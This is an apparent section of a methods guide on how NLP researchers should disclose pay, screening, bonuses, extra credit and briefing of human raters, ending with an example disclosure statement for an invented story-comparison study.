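Authors submitting to the main language-technology conferences complete the Responsible NLP checklist, which has questions about how they recruited and paid participants and whether the payment was adequate given, for example, where the participants live. Asking whether pay was adequate is better than asking whether it exceeded some minimum, but neither this checklist nor the NeurIPS one specifically covers the bonus rule, unpaid screening or rejections.

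The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for recording how an evaluation was run, asks whether the raters were paid (counting course credit as payment), whether they already knew the researchers, and whether any of the researchers were among them. Answers to these questions would have revealed the most important facts about Karpinska and colleagues' first group of teachers and about Kruthof's raters. Loakman and colleagues propose a shorter "evaluation statement", in which researchers would also disclose a decision not to pay. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (2021) offers another checklist and lists compensation, instructions, interface and time among the design choices that affect results.

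### What raters know beforehand

Before agreeing to take part, raters need to know the pay, how long the task will probably take, any risks, and what could make them lose their pay. Readers of the study need all of this information, plus anything the researchers withheld from the raters.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from raters. Karpinska and colleagues did not tell raters that a machine had written some of the stories, and the students who worked on *Flaw or Artifact?* knew that their labels were for a research paper but not what it was about. By contrast, in one part of *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of automatic translation judges, the researchers told translators that they would review reports by a language model and that the researchers would compare their annotations from before and after seeing its hints. Some translators may have tried to look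 consistent or open to correction, a possibility that readers can consider only because the paper reports what the translators knew.

An announcement can change behaviour even when the money stays the same. The promise of basic pay did so for Ho and colleagues' proofreaders, as did the assurance about honesty in Weaver and Prelec's experiments. Other announcements made no clear difference, such as Shaw, Horton and Chen's warning of a review and Jakesch and colleagues' bonus. Announcing who qualifies can do harm, as it did in the flu vaccine survey. Papers should therefore reproduce the wording that raters saw and state the amount they finally received.

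Universities regulate some of this wording. The University of Oregon's *Guidance on Compensation* (2016) covers how to describe payment in the research plan and recruitment materials. The University of Arizona's *Compensation of Subjects* (2024) requires its ethics board to check that recruitment materials contain no language that may influence a person's decision to take part. Researchers can still tell raters that some items are checks without saying which ones.

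### Fair pay and pressure on students

The usual argument for a minimum rate is that crowdworkers have little bargaining power. Someone may freely accept $3 an hour and still be treated unfairly, because the researcher sets the rate and the worker's other options are worse. With a fixed budget, doubling the pay halves the number of ratings, which makes the margin of error about 40% wider. That is a better reason to ask for a larger budget or run a smaller study than to underpay raters.

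Ethics boards also worry about paying too much, since a large sum might persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. UC Irvine's *Participant Compensation* (2022) states that payment does not count as a benefit of a study, so researchers cannot use generous pay to justify a risk. Overpayment is usually a minor concern when people compare summaries, but it is more serious when they have to read violent or abusive text for hours.

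In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that language technology researchers have focused on wages and neglected other harms to crowdworkers. They point out that the American rules on human subjects did not anticipate online crowdsourcing, and they recommend returning to the principles behind those rules, which are respect for persons, avoiding harm and sharing burdens fairly. On this view, a researcher who pays $20 an hour for rating hateful messages still has to warn people about what they will read and let them stop.

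Extra credit creates a different kind of pressure, because it matters most to students who are close to failing and the person offering it may also mark their work. Balepur and colleagues provided their alternative assignments for this reason. An alternative only protects students if it takes about as much work as the study. A student choosing between 30 minutes of trivia and two hours of coding has little real choice. Researchers could check this by timing a few students on both.

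Offering students an alternative assignment for the same credit may also affect the ratings. Students who find the study tedious can choose the alternative, so those who take part are probably more willing to read carefully, though they may also be less typical of the class. Researchers should therefore report how many students chose the alternative.

### A model statement

For an invented study in which people compared stories by two language models, a full disclosure might read:

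> We recruited 60 raters on Prolific and 40 students from a psychology course at our university. No member of the research team rated stories. Ninety people on Prolific took a three-minute screening test, and we paid each of them 75 cents whether or not they passed. The 60 we admitted received $6 for comparing 30 pairs of stories. The median time, including instructions, was 25 minutes, or $14.40 an hour. The slowest quarter took at least 32 minutes and earned $11.25 an hour or less. We promised another $1 for correctly answering at least four of five hidden questions with known answers, and 41 people earned it. Students received extra credit worth 1% of the course grade, whatever their answers, and no bonus. They could instead earn the credit by summarizing an article, which took about as long in a pilot, and six other students did so. The lecturer saw who had earned the credit but not how.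 Before anyone agreed to take part, we told them the reward, the expected time, any bonus rule and that some items had known answers. We told them only afterwards that language models had written the stories. The full wording is in the appendix. We said we would reject only unfinished work, and rejected none. We excluded four Prolific raters who failed both attention checks, but paid them in full. Including them changes model A's win rate from 56% to 55%. Our university's ethics board approved the study.
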